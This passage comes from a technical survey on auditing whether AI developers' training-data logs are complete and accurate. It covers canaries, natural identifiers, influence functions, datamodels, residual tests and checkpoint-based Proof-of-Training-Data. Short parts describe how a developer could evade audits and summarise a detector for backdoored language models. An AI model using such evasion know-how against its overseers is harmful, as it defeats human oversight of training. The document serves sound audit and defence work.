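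Marks from different owners can interfere with one another. Wei and colleagues also tried replacing letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets, which readers can't notice but which changes how the text is tokenized. When several owners used this method independently, their marks became harder to detect, because most words have only a few such spellings and the model had trained on many of them. Random strings hardly interfered with one another. In *UniAud*, Liu and Xiong (2025) warn more generally that records planted in the same training run can affect each other's scores. With independent draws, this interference lowers the rank test's power but doesn't change its false positive rate.

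### Random strings that are already in the data

All of these methods require someone to mark the data before the developer collects it, so they can't help with a model that already exists. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) extends Wei and colleagues' use of hashes into a general test for unmarked data. Hashes, shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency wallet addresses have a known format and effectively random content, so anyone can generate new ones from the same distribution long after the originals were posted.

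For each of 100 identifiers in a suspect collection, Rossi and colleagues generated 127 alternatives. They computed several membership scores for all 128 strings and trained a classifier to combine them, testing it only on identifiers it had not trained on. They then ranked each real identifier among its alternatives. If the model did not train on the collection, the 100 ranks should be spread evenly from 1 to 128. They checked this with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far a set of numbers departs from an expected distribution.

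They ran the test on three Pythia models, with up to 12 billion parameters, and on a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo. The p-value was below 0.01 for every collection in the models' training data. The seven p-values for collections the models had not trained on ranged from 0.066 to 0.96, so there were no false positives at the 0.01 threshold. Maini and colleagues had used 1,000 records on each side.

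Seven negative checks are too few to measure a false positive rate, but the method depends on them less than ordinary dataset inference does, because its guarantee comes from the randomness of the identifiers. The method can fail if the generated strings don't match the format of the real identifiers. When Rossi and colleagues generated strings with the wrong mixture of capital and small letters, the test was positive whether or not training had happened. An auditor should therefore repeat the test, using the same generator, on identifiers from documents published after training ended. A positive result there would reveal a mistake in the format.

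The signal's strength also varied with the type of text. On the largest Pythia model, the loss alone separated real identifiers from generated ones with an AUC of 0.718 for GitHub code, but only 0.503 for StackExchange posts. The combined test still detected the StackExchange data, but an auditor with only a handful of identifiers from such a source is unlikely to detect it.

Many texts contain no hashes. Rossi and colleagues instead treated the numbers in school mathematics problems as the random part. They replaced the numbers in each problem with others that gave a consistent answer, and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on 100 of the problems. The test gave a p-value of about 0.000002. Numbers are a less secure basis for the test than hashes, because people don't choose the numbers in a problem uniformly at random. A teacher may prefer 48 to 47 because it has more divisors,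 and a model could assign 48 a higher probability without having trained on her problem.

Another weakness of natural identifiers for a log audit is that they are rarely unique to one source. The hash of a popular software release may appear on thousands of pages. If the weekly model has a very low loss on a hash from an unlogged forum, the auditor has to check whether any logged document contains the same hash. The most useful identifiers appear in the suspect source but nowhere in the log.

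### Filtering and deduplication

A canary can disappear before training begins, because developers remove duplicate passages, discard text that looks like noise, and strip the code from web pages. Removing duplicate documents does little harm to canaries, but removing repeated sequences within and between documents could reduce 1,000 copies of a canary to one. Meeus and colleagues think sequence-level removal is unlikely to become standard, because it takes a lot of computing power and can make the model worse. They also found that common filters based on fixed rules or on how predictable the text is did not remove their canaries. But their canaries imitate human writing, and a string of 80 random characters might not survive the same filters.

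In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), Shilov and colleagues propose a way to keep canaries from being removed by deduplication. A model's memory of a sequence builds up from near-duplicates as well as exact copies, so the data owner can change a few tokens in each copy to hide them from a search for exact repeats. They acknowledge that a developer who knows about such canaries and wants to remove them probably can.

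*Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) replaces random strings with invented facts in ordinary prose, which are harder for a filter to distinguish from the rest of the text. The auditor can test for them by asking the finished model a question, without access to token probabilities. The rank test still applies if the owner draws the fact at random from a list of equally suitable ones. *LexiMark* (2025) instead replaces unpredictable words with even less predictable synonyms. The marks are hard to notice, but a rule selects the synonyms, so the unpublished alternatives were not equally likely to be chosen. An owner who wanted the rank test's guarantee would have to choose randomly between synonyms.

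Marks in computer code appear fairly robust. Qu and colleagues tried two filters designed to find tampered training data, and both removed marked and unmarked files at about the same rate. RepoMark still detected 78% of the repositories after one filter and 87% after the other. When the developer renamed every variable that might carry a mark, RepoMark still detected about two-thirds of the repositories or slightly more. The renaming also reduced the share of programming problems the model could solve within 100 attempts from 15.2% to 12.8%.

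A developer can also weaken canaries by training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the model, usually by adding noise to each adjustment of the weights. In its simplest form, it guarantees that the power of any membership test is at most e^ε times its false positive rate, where the developer sets ε. With ε at 1, a test with a 1% false positive rate can detect a canary in a single record at most 2.7% of the time. The guarantee weakens quickly if many records contain the same string. Huang and colleagues report that differential privacy weakened their test but also made the model significantly less useful.

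When filtering removes canaries, the chance of detecting each unlogged source falls proportionally. If the power is 0.6 for canaries that reach the training data, but the developer's cleaning removes half of them, the chance of detecting each unlogged source falls from 12% to 6%. The chance of detecting at least one of five such sources then falls from 47% to 27%. For logged sources, the auditor can count the surviving canaries in the archived copies. Nobody can check this for unlogged sources, so the auditor has to assume that the developer cleaned them in the same way.

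The weekly model selects its own documents, and its selection software might rate a page lower for containing a canary's 80 meaningless characters. Marked pages would then be less likely to enter the training data than similar unmarked pages, so the auditor would find fewer omissions than the canaries' coverage suggests. The auditor could estimate this effect by submitting pages to the selection software both with and without a canary.

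### Innocent routes to a logged source

The rank test can show that a model trained on the canary, but the canary may not have come from the page where the Herald put it. Another website might have copied the page, including its hidden code. A reader might have found the string and posted it on a forum. A different model might have trained on the Herald's page and reproduced the string in synthetic text, which the developer then bought. If the log lists any of these documents, a positive result doesn't show that the log is incomplete.

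Canaries remove part of the difficulty that near-duplicates cause for ordinary tests. Training on the versions of the ferry story that other papers had already printed can't make a model favour the Herald's canary, because the canary didn't exist when they appeared. Only copies made from the marked page can contain it, and the auditor can search the log's archived texts for the exact string, which is far easier than searching for every text that resembles the story.

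If the search finds the canary in a logged document, the log may explain the result, and the auditor has no grounds to call it incomplete unless the trace seems much too strong for the number of copies listed. If the search finds nothing, either the model trained on an unlogged text or the archived copies differ from the texts that the developer used. The copies could differ by accident, for example if the archive stores a page after software has stripped its hidden code but the model trained on the page with the code intact. An auditor should therefore ask the developer to archive each document exactly as it entered training.

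The Herald can make the route easier to trace by using a different canary for each page, changing it every month, and giving different canaries to different crawlers. If the weekly model trained on a string that the Herald served only to that model's crawler, the string is much less likely to have come from a copy on someone else's website. If it trained on the string served to a search engine, the auditor should first look for a dataset that the developer obtained from a third party and check whether the log lists it.

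## Influence functions and datamodels: crediting behaviour to logged data

Data attribution starts from something the model does, such as answering a question about the ferry accident, and traces it back to the logged documents, whereas membership tests and canaries start from a text and look for its trace in the model. An auditor might hope to find omissions with attribution, because if the logged documents can't account for the answer, the model may have trained on something else.

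Attribution can mean searching the training data for text that matches the model's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying models, distinguishes this from gradient-based attribution, which can also find influential records that the model doesn't reproduce. The methods below use gradients or retraining.

### Contribution as a counterfactual

The contribution of a record z is the change in some output if the developer had left z out:

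contribution of z = f(S without z) − f(S),

where S is the training data and f(S) is the loss on that output for a model trained on S. Suppose the weekly model's loss on the correct answer to the ferry question is 0.9, and a copy trained without the Courier's story would have a loss of 1.4. The story's contribution is then 0.5.

Measuring a record's effect on a model directly takes one retraining per record. Two models trained on the same data also differ by chance. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) divides the error of any prediction into a part that a better method could reduce and a part that comes from randomness in training. Fixing the starting weights and the order of the data removes the random part, and the question is then about one specific model. An auditor cares about that question, but has to get the starting weights and the data order from the developer.

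### The influence function

The influence function estimates a record's contribution without retraining the model. It comes from robust statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to deep learning.

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on record z for a model with weights θ, and suppose that training finds the weights θ* with the lowest average loss over n records. Now add a small extra weight ε to record z, so that training minimises

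(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ).

At the minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how the loss curves in each direction. Removing the record means setting ε to −1/n. By the chain rule, the loss on an output z′ then changes by about

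I(z, z′) = (1/n) ∇L(z′, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

The score is large and positive when training on the record and training on the output would push the weights in similar directions. The inverse Hessian amplifies directions in which the loss is nearly flat, because a small push there moves the weights a long way.

A model with a single weight, θ, shows how accurate the formula can be. Suppose the model represents 100 numbers by θ, and its loss on a number x is ½(x − θ)². The best θ is the average of the numbers, say 50, and H is 1. For the number 80, the gradient is 50 − 80 = −30, so the formula predicts that removing 80 would change θ by −30/100 = −0.3. The actual change is 4,920/99 − 50 ≈ −0.303.

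### Approximations for large models

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that neural networks usually violate both conditions. Developers rarely train to a minimum, and the loss may be flat or curve downward in some directions. If the loss is flat in any direction, the Hessian has no inverse.

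The standard remedy is to replace H with G + λI. G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that has no negative curvature, and λI adds a little curvature in every direction, which is called damping. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) showed that this replacement also changes what the score estimates. According to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), the damped formula describes adjusting a finished model to raise or lower its loss on one record, with a penalty for moving the weights or changing the outputs. The score therefore estimates what would happen if the finished model partly forgot the Courier's story, whereas someone auditing the log needs to know what would have happened if the developer had never used it.

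Large models require further approximations. The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has a billion billion entries, so it is too large to store or invert. Sindlinger and colleagues compare three substitutes. The crudest, gradient similarity, leaves out the Hessian and compares the two gradients directly. TrackStar compresses the gradients and estimates the curvature from how their components vary together. K-FAC represents the curvature of each layer with two small matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces a trillion entries to about two million.

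### Datamodels

A datamodel predicts an output from a list of which records were in the training set. In its usual linear form, the prediction is

g = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ,

where xⱼ is 1 if record j was in the training set and 0 if it was not, and bⱼ is that record's estimated contribution. The output here might be the model's margin on a question, meaning the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the likeliest wrong one. Suppose b₀ is 0.4, and the coefficients are 0.5 for the Courier's story, 0.2 for a notice from the port authority, and −0.1 for a page about a different accident. The predicted margin is 1.0 with all three documents and 0.5 without the Courier's story.

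In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) fit the coefficients by retraining. They trained 300,000 small image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and recorded every classifier's margin on every picture. For each picture, they regressed the margins on which training pictures each classifier had seen, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. The predictions for new random halves correlated above 0.99 with the actual average margins. Using the datamodels, they also found that for half the test pictures, removing fewer than 200 chosen training pictures (0.4% of the total) was enough to make the classifier wrong.

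Each of those classifiers took about 17 seconds to train. For a model that takes a week, 300,000 consecutive runs would take about 5,700 years. A datamodel also describes the average model that a training procedure produces, not the specific model under audit.

### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers check attribution methods with the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. They remove random subsets of the training data, retrain a model without each subset, and compare the actual losses with those the attribution method predicted. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the two, which depends only on their order. A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets perfectly, and 0 means its ranking was no better than chance.

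A method can therefore have a perfect LDS and still predict effects of the wrong size. If it predicts that removing three subsets will raise the loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and the actual increases are 0.3, 0.9 and 1.0, the LDS is 1. Ilyas and Engstrom found that two leading methods, TRAK and EK-FAC (a refinement of K-FAC), gave predictions of the wrong order of magnitude. Such errors matter little for ranking documents, but an auditor needs accurate magnitudes to tell whether the logged data explain *all* of a behaviour.

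### What attribution cannot show about a log

Influence functions and datamodels assign credit only to records the auditor supplies. Calculating a record's influence score requires its text to compute the gradient, and a datamodel has coefficients only for records in its pool. So neither method can identify a record that is missing from the log. If the weekly model was secretly trained on the Herald's story and the log lists only the port authority's notice, either method will still rank the logged documents, perhaps with the notice at the top.

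An auditor who already suspects that the developer trained on the Herald's story can compute an influence score for it, because the formula works on any text. But a high score would show only that training on the story would push the weights in much the same direction as training on the answer, not that the developer used the story. For the same reason, a high score doesn't confirm a log entry. If the developer used the Herald's version but the log lists the Courier's instead, the false entry may get most of the credit. Auditors need membership inference to test whether the developer used either version.

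A near-zero score is also poor evidence that an entry went unused. Suppose the model trained on both newspapers' versions, and removing either one would leave its loss on the ferry answer at 0.9, while removing both would raise it to 2.4. Each version then contributes zero, although together they lower the loss by 1.5. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models acquire grammar, lists this kind of redundancy among the limitations of influence functions.

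A logged page can score near zero because the model memorised it. If the model gives every token on the page a probability close to 1, the gradient of the loss on that page is close to zero, and so is the page's influence score for every output. Some methods rescale all gradients to the same length, which avoids this problem but can exaggerate the influence of very short texts. Each score also applies to only one output, so a page with no influence on the ferry answer may have a large influence on a recipe.

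Some records leave almost no trace in the weights for any method to find. *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness* (Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine, 2025) derives an upper limit on how much a model's weights can reveal about whether a record was in the training data. The limit is lower when the record's gradients resemble those of other records, as they would for a page of standard legal terms.

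### How well attribution works on language models

Early results were discouraging. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that influence estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow image classifiers but often wrong for deep and wide ones. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, reported poor performance in most of their tests. They blame errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning reached a minimum. Most fundamentally, they argue that a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour.

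In a more controlled test, Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, both with and without the sentences that show a particular grammatical pattern or link the two halves of a fact. They then checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly for the test questions that only the model trained on them got right.

The results depended on the pattern. For phrases like "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the pattern. For reflexive pronouns, as in "the boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, compared with 100% for an ordinary keyword search. For facts, the best result was 35%. When K-FAC ranked Wikipedia sentences for a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Most of the other highly ranked sentences were relevant in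 some way, so the method wasn't picking at random. But an auditor usually wouldn't find the source of a fact at the top of the list.

MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, differentiates through the whole training run instead of using the Hessian formula. Starting from the finished model, it works back one training step at a time, computing how the output depends on the weights before that step and on each record in the batch. This gives the exact effect of a tiny change in each record's weight in the training loss. In tests that removed a random 1% of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

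Explaining an output this accurately takes three to five times as much computing power as training the model, and the auditor has to repeat the work for each output. The method needs the exact data order and settings used in training, and it works only if small changes to the data have smooth effects, which many standard training procedures don't guarantee. Because it extrapolates from tiny changes, its predictions get worse when the auditor removes a larger share of the data.

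The success with fine-tuning also does not carry over to training from scratch. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC on small GPT-2-style models that learned arithmetic from a mixture of web text and worked problems. Over a full training run, the numbers grew until 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting their growth produced usable numbers, but the predictions were still too poor to use. The table combines their results with the Gemma result.

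| Model | Part of training that MAGIC covered | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Whole fine-tuning run | 0.97 |
| 152 million parameters | Four separate stretches of 100 steps | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| 86 million parameters | One stretch of 400 steps | −0.08 |
| 86 million parameters | Full training run of 30,518 steps | 0.17 and 0.22 (two runs) |

The 400-step test also used smaller batches than the better-performing tests on the same model, so its length may not be the only reason it failed. Still, it appears an auditor can trust these scores only over a short stretch of training from a saved checkpoint, and only after checking some of them by retraining.

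Lee and colleagues also found that the ranking of individual blocks of text did not carry over to another run. When they changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight adjustments), the correlation between the old and new rankings was at most 0.09. Patterns across types of data were more consistent, with worked examples and simple arithmetic facts overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks in every run. An auditor can therefore be more confident in a claim about a logged collection than in one about a logged page.

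### Behaviour that the log does not predict

An auditor could compare a model's observed behaviour with the behaviour predicted from the logged data. A large difference, or residual, might point to an omission, although attribution can't identify the omitted record.

Suppose the auditor asks the weekly model a technical question whose answer appears in a confidential repair manual. The auditor retrains ten models on the logged data, and their margins on the question average 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3. On average, then, they make the correct answer about three times as likely as the best wrong one. The weekly model's margin is 2.7, which makes the correct answer about 15 times as likely. The residual is 1.5, or

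(2.7 − 1.2) / 0.3 = 5 standard deviations.

If margins follow a normal curve and the auditor knows the true average and standard deviation, a result this high would occur by chance about once in 3.5 million times. If the auditor instead estimates both from only ten models, it would occur about once in 2,000 times. Without assuming a normal curve, the auditor can say only that the weekly model ranked highest of 11, which would happen by chance one time in 11.

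The prediction has to come from models trained on the logged data, either by averaging their outputs or by fitting a datamodel to them. It can't come from an influence function, which starts with the audited model's actual output and adds the estimated effect of changing the logged records. If no records are changed, the prediction equals the observed output, so the residual is zero even if half the training data is missing from the log.

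The test therefore takes a lot of compute, and for a large model it may be feasible only for a fine-tuning stage. An auditor who can retrain from the developer's checkpoints can also use segment retraining, which compares the resulting weights directly.

The same test could point to false entries. Suppose the log lists 5,000 examples of safe behaviour. If models retrained with those examples refuse dangerous requests far more often than the weekly model does, the developer may never have trained the weekly model on them.

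### Other explanations for a residual

If the residual is five standard deviations, the weekly model probably didn't come from the procedure the auditor repeated, but missing data is only one possible reason for the mismatch.

The recorded training settings may be wrong. When Lee and colleagues increased one stabilising term in the optimizer, their 86-million-parameter model went from solving 189 of 200 test problems to solving none, with no change in the data. If a developer recorded that setting incorrectly, an auditor who trusted the record would find a very large residual even if the log were complete. Errors in the recorded number of passes through the data or the order of the documents could have similar, if smaller, effects. A residual could also arise if the archived copy differs from the text the model trained on, or if the model was changed after the logged training ended.

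Records can also interact, which a linear datamodel doesn't capture because it adds up separate contributions. For example, each half of a manual might raise the margin by 0.2 alone, but both together might raise it by 1.5 because the answer requires both. If the manual were split into many pieces, a random half of the log would rarely contain all of them, so a datamodel fitted on such halves could badly underestimate the margin of a model trained on every piece. Retraining on the full log avoids this problem.

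Estimator error adds further uncertainty. Suppose the prediction of 1.2 comes from a datamodel whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.6. Combining this with the 0.3 from chance in training gives a standard deviation of √(0.6² + 0.3²), or 0.67, so the residual falls from 5 standard deviations to 2.2. A residual that high would occur by chance about once in 80 times. An auditor who asked 1,000 questions would find about 13 of them even with a complete log, and could easily mistake the largest for evidence of missing data.

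Attribution errors can be large even when the log is correct. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that follow the training run step by step. Most of these methods assume a simple optimizer, but developers almost always use the more complicated AdamW. In one test on GPT-2, accounting for AdamW raised the correlation between predicted and true effects from 0.48 to 0.84. Treating each effect as linear caused further errors, which grew with the learning rate and the length of training. Hardware noise also added a small amount of error.

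An auditor can narrow down these explanations by running the same comparison on questions that only the logged data should affect. If the retrained models match the weekly model on hundreds of these questions and differ from it only on repair manuals, wrong settings become a less likely explanation. They are still possible because a setting can affect some abilities more than others.

### Whether the residual test would find omissions

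No published experiment appears to use residuals to check a training log. The idea is an inference from how attribution works, and its error rates are unknown. Some existing experiments suggest roughly what it could detect.

In the experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues, the model trained on everything can represent the audited model, and the filtered training data can represent a log with omissions. For one grammatical pattern, the use of words such as "anymore" that normally need a negative, the full model got 86% of the test pairs right. The model trained without the relevant sentences got 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so an auditor with that log would have seen a gap of 32 percentage points. For facts in Wikipedia, the full model scored 20.5% and the gap was only 3.2 points, even though the researchers had removed every sentence they could find that linked the two halves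 of each fact the full model had learned. They trained only one model of each kind, so it is unknown how much of this small gap is due to chance. A large omission can therefore have little effect on behaviour if other documents support the same answers.

Another result from Lee and colleagues suggests that a residual may mislead an auditor about the subject of the missing data. They trained one model on code and another on web text, then trained both on arithmetic for the same 800 steps. The model trained on code solved 130 of 200 problems, and the one trained on web text solved 26. If a developer had logged web text in place of the code, an auditor would have found a large unexplained ability in arithmetic and would probably have looked for missing arithmetic data.

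The closest tested method is an anomaly detector. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, ask how well a set of trusted examples can explain a model's output. They make many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and record each copy's loss on the output and on each trusted example. If the losses rise and fall together, the output probably depends on the same internal mechanisms as the trusted examples. If they don't, the detector flags the output.

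They tested the detector on language models in which other training had planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. It separated triggered outputs from normal ones with an AUC of at least 0.98. An auditor could try using the logged documents as the trusted set, without retraining anything.

But an omitted novel is much less distinctive than a backdoor, since a model probably processes it in the same way as the novels in the log. The detector also did much worse on image classifiers when fewer training pictures carried the trigger. Its effectiveness rating was 0.93 when 5% of them did but 0.63 when only 0.1% did, on a scale where 0.5 means no protection. It can also flag inputs just because they are unlike the trusted examples, so it might flag a strange question even if the log were complete.

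For now, a residual is best treated as a reason to look for candidates on a particular subject. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which studies models for tabular data, similarly treats attribution scores as supporting evidence and uses retraining to test whether the data they point to affected the behaviour.

### When the developer computes the attributions

Attribution takes the training data, the weights and a lot of computing power, so the only one able to do it may be the developer under audit, who has an interest in the results. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, showed that someone can systematically tamper with influence scores. Their experiments used logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model, so they don't show how easy tampering would be with a language model.

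Even without tampering, a developer has to choose the damping, the Hessian approximation, and whether to rescale the gradients. Each choice can change the ranking, so an auditor should fix these choices before seeing any scores and ask for the code as well as the results.

It is hard to check the scores by retraining only a few models. Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, give the example of a developer that pays data owners in proportion to their scores and halves every score to save money. An auditor who retrains models on random subsets might measure a prediction error of 0.22 and accept the scores, without knowing that the error would have been 0.022 with the unaltered scores.

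In their protocol, the auditor estimates how far the developer's scores are from the best possible linear prediction, without computing the best scores. If the developer cheats, the auditor will, with high probability, either detect it or still end up with nearly optimal scores. The number of models the auditor has to retrain doesn't depend on the number of training records. It grows with the square of the precision, so halving the permitted error roughly quadruples the number. This is far fewer models than fitting a datamodel requires, but still far too many to be practical for a large language model.

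The protocol also starts from a training set that both sides have agreed on. The developer and the auditor train models only on subsets of that data, and the protocol never uses the model the developer released. A developer could therefore leave 500 pirated novels out of the log, compute accurate attributions for everything else, and pass.

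## Testing a whole log against saved checkpoints

If a log is accurate, training the first of two saved checkpoints on the data listed between them should produce the second. Repeating the whole run costs too much, so the auditor has to rerun a sample of these segments and check whether the results are close to the saved checkpoints, since hardware noise usually prevents an exact match.

### Proof-of-learning and Proof-of-Training-Data

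The idea of checking a training record stretch by stretch comes from proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 to let people prove they did the work of training a model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. The owner keeps the checkpoints, the data used at each step, and the training settings. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and measures the distance between the new weights and the recorded ones. The stretch passes if the distance is below a threshold that allows for hardware noise.

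Choi and colleagues set a stricter standard for Proof-of-Training-Data than the one for proof-of-learning. It has to defeat any computationally feasible method of cheating, not just methods that take less computing power than the original training. The standard is stricter because a developer with a false log owns the real checkpoints and only has to misreport the data. That is easier than the task facing a thief who has only the finished weights and would struggle to invent a plausible history for them.

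The developer gives the auditor a transcript, which consists of the data in order, the training settings (including random seeds) and the checkpoints. If D* is the data used and D the data listed, a valid protocol must satisfy

Pr[accept] ≥ 1 − δ₁ when D = D*, and
Pr[reject] ≥ 1 − δ₂ when D ≠ D*,

where δ₁ is the risk of rejecting an honest log and δ₂ the risk of accepting a false one. Both must be far below one half.

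A protocol needs two properties to meet this standard. Faithfulness means that the auditor can detect checkpoints that training on the listed data could not have produced. Uniqueness means that the developer can't find a second dataset that would have led to the same weights. Without uniqueness, a developer could claim that the run started from weights almost identical to the finished model's, which would leave very little training to explain.

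Choi and colleagues propose a set of tests, but do not claim that these provably meet the standard. Most of the tests need little enough compute to run on every segment (the stretch between two neighbouring checkpoints), and they reserve retraining for segments that look suspicious.

### The jump in memorisation

The cheap tests use the memorisation score M, the average loss on held-out records minus the loss on the record in question. With checkpoints, the auditor can measure how much the score rose while the model was supposedly training on that record:

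Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁),

where d is a record from segment i, Wᵢ₋₁ is the checkpoint before the segment and Wᵢ the one after it. If a page's memorisation is 0.05 before its segment and 0.20 after, the jump is 0.15. A cookie notice might score 0.90 at both checkpoints, but its jump would be zero. The comparison therefore removes most of the error that predictable text causes in a plain loss test.

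In GPT-2, the average jump was largest in the segment where the log placed the data. The pattern disappeared when Choi and colleagues substituted a different data order, which shows that it came from the order used in training. The pattern was clearer in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters than in one with 70 million. It seemed to weaken near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

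The jumps also give an upper limit on the share of a segment's logged data that the developer skipped. Suppose the auditor finds the value below which the lowest 10% of held-out records' jumps fall. Records that the model did train on should rarely have jumps that low, so perhaps only 2% of them fall below the value. If the developer skipped half of the logged records, the skipped half would behave like held-out records, and the share of all logged records below the value would be

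½ × 2% + ½ × 10% = 6%.

The auditor sees the 6% and the 10%, but not the 2%. Since that unknown share can't be less than zero, the skipped share κ is at most

λ = (share of logged records below the value) / (share of held-out records below it) = 6% / 10% = 60%.

The true figure in the example is 50%. If the developer had skipped nothing, λ would be 20%, so a positive λ doesn't prove that any entry is false. The auditor can use λ to find segments that might have many false entries and are worth retraining.

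### What the tests found on GPT-2

Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text for 18,000 steps. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments of about 490 million tokens each. They then simulated several kinds of cheating and ran the memorisation tests on a random 1% of the data.

Researchers simulated false entries by skipping 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's listed data during training. Over 20 random seeds, λ consistently distinguished honest segments from ones with false entries, even when only 5% of the data was skipped. Single-record tests do much worse on pretraining data. Here, the auditor pools many records and compares checkpoints from just before and just after training on them, when their effect on the model is strongest.

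The researchers simulated omissions by adding unlogged data to one segment, either 50% more of the same kind of web text or 5% computer code from GitHub. The memorisation test did not detect the omissions, because the auditor can run it only on records in the log, and the model had trained on all of those.

Two other tests did reveal the additions. The simpler one measures how far the weights moved during each segment, ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖, and the altered segment stood out as a spike. The other is segment retraining, in which the auditor starts from Wᵢ₋₁, trains on the logged data, and compares the result Ŵᵢ with the checkpoint that the developer reported. The error is

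‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ divided by the average of ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ and ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖.

If the reported and retrained checkpoints are each a distance of 10 from the starting checkpoint and 0.5 from each other, the error is 5%. The auditor compares this with the error between honest repetitions of the same segment. Even the smaller addition put the reported checkpoint measurably farther from the retrained one than honest repetitions were from each other.

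The weight-change test is easier to fool than retraining. A developer could avoid the spike by skipping as much logged data as it secretly added, which would keep the total amount of training normal, although the skipped entries should then show up in λ. If the developer added a little secret data to every segment, all the weight changes would be larger and none would stand out. The protocol therefore also retrains some randomly chosen segments.

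Choi and colleagues also tried invented checkpoints. When they joined the first part of one training run to the last part of another, the weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorisation of the data listed before the join. They then hid the jump by inserting checkpoints that blended the weights on either side, but these lacked the usual memorisation of the data that had supposedly produced them.

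The tests that need no retraining take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. For each segment, the auditor calculates losses on four samples, each 1% of the segment's size. Calculating a loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓. Retraining takes far more, about 5.6% of the original computation for each of the 18 segments.

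Choi and colleagues say that these methods would miss a modest amount of data added within a few segments, so the methods can't yet detect copyright violations or the few records needed to plant a backdoor. They also warn that a developer might hide large changes by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it reported, and that cheats that fail separately might work in combination.

### The odds of retraining the right segment

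Suppose the cheap tests raise no suspicion, and the auditor can afford to retrain three of the 18 segments. If the developer altered only one, a random choice will include it 3/18 of the time, or 17%. If it altered nine, the chance that all three choices miss is

(9/18) × (8/17) × (7/16) ≈ 10%,

so the auditor will retrain at least one altered segment about 90% of the time.

| Segments retrained | Share of original training cost | 1 segment altered | 3 altered | 9 altered |
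|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | 17% | 44% | 90% |
| 6 | 33% | 33% | 73% | 99.5% |
| 9 | 50% | 50% | 90% | Over 99.9% |

These figures assume that retraining always exposes an altered segment. If only one segment is altered, the chance of finding it equals the share of training the auditor repeats, and saving checkpoints more often doesn't change this. Closer checkpoints do make each comparison more sensitive, because noise has less time to build up and a given amount of extra data is a larger part of the segment.

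The auditor also needs hardware that can rerun a segment. If the developer's cluster is too expensive or specialised for the auditor to match, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer rerun the chosen segment and save checkpoints closer together. The auditor could then choose one of these shorter segments, and repeat the process until one is short enough to check independently.

Choosing segments by their appearance saves work only if the cheating leaves a visible sign. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for checking fine-tuning that a customer has paid another company to do, keeps sealed records of the loss and the size of the weight updates, and uses them to decide which segments to replay. In tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this reduced the median audit time by 49% and 67% when the cheating involved the learning rate. When the company skipped updates in segments that didn't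 look suspicious, the audit took 38% longer. A careful developer would presumably cheat in segments that don't look suspicious, so an auditor should always keep part of the budget for replaying segments chosen at random.

### Whether two logs can account for the same weights

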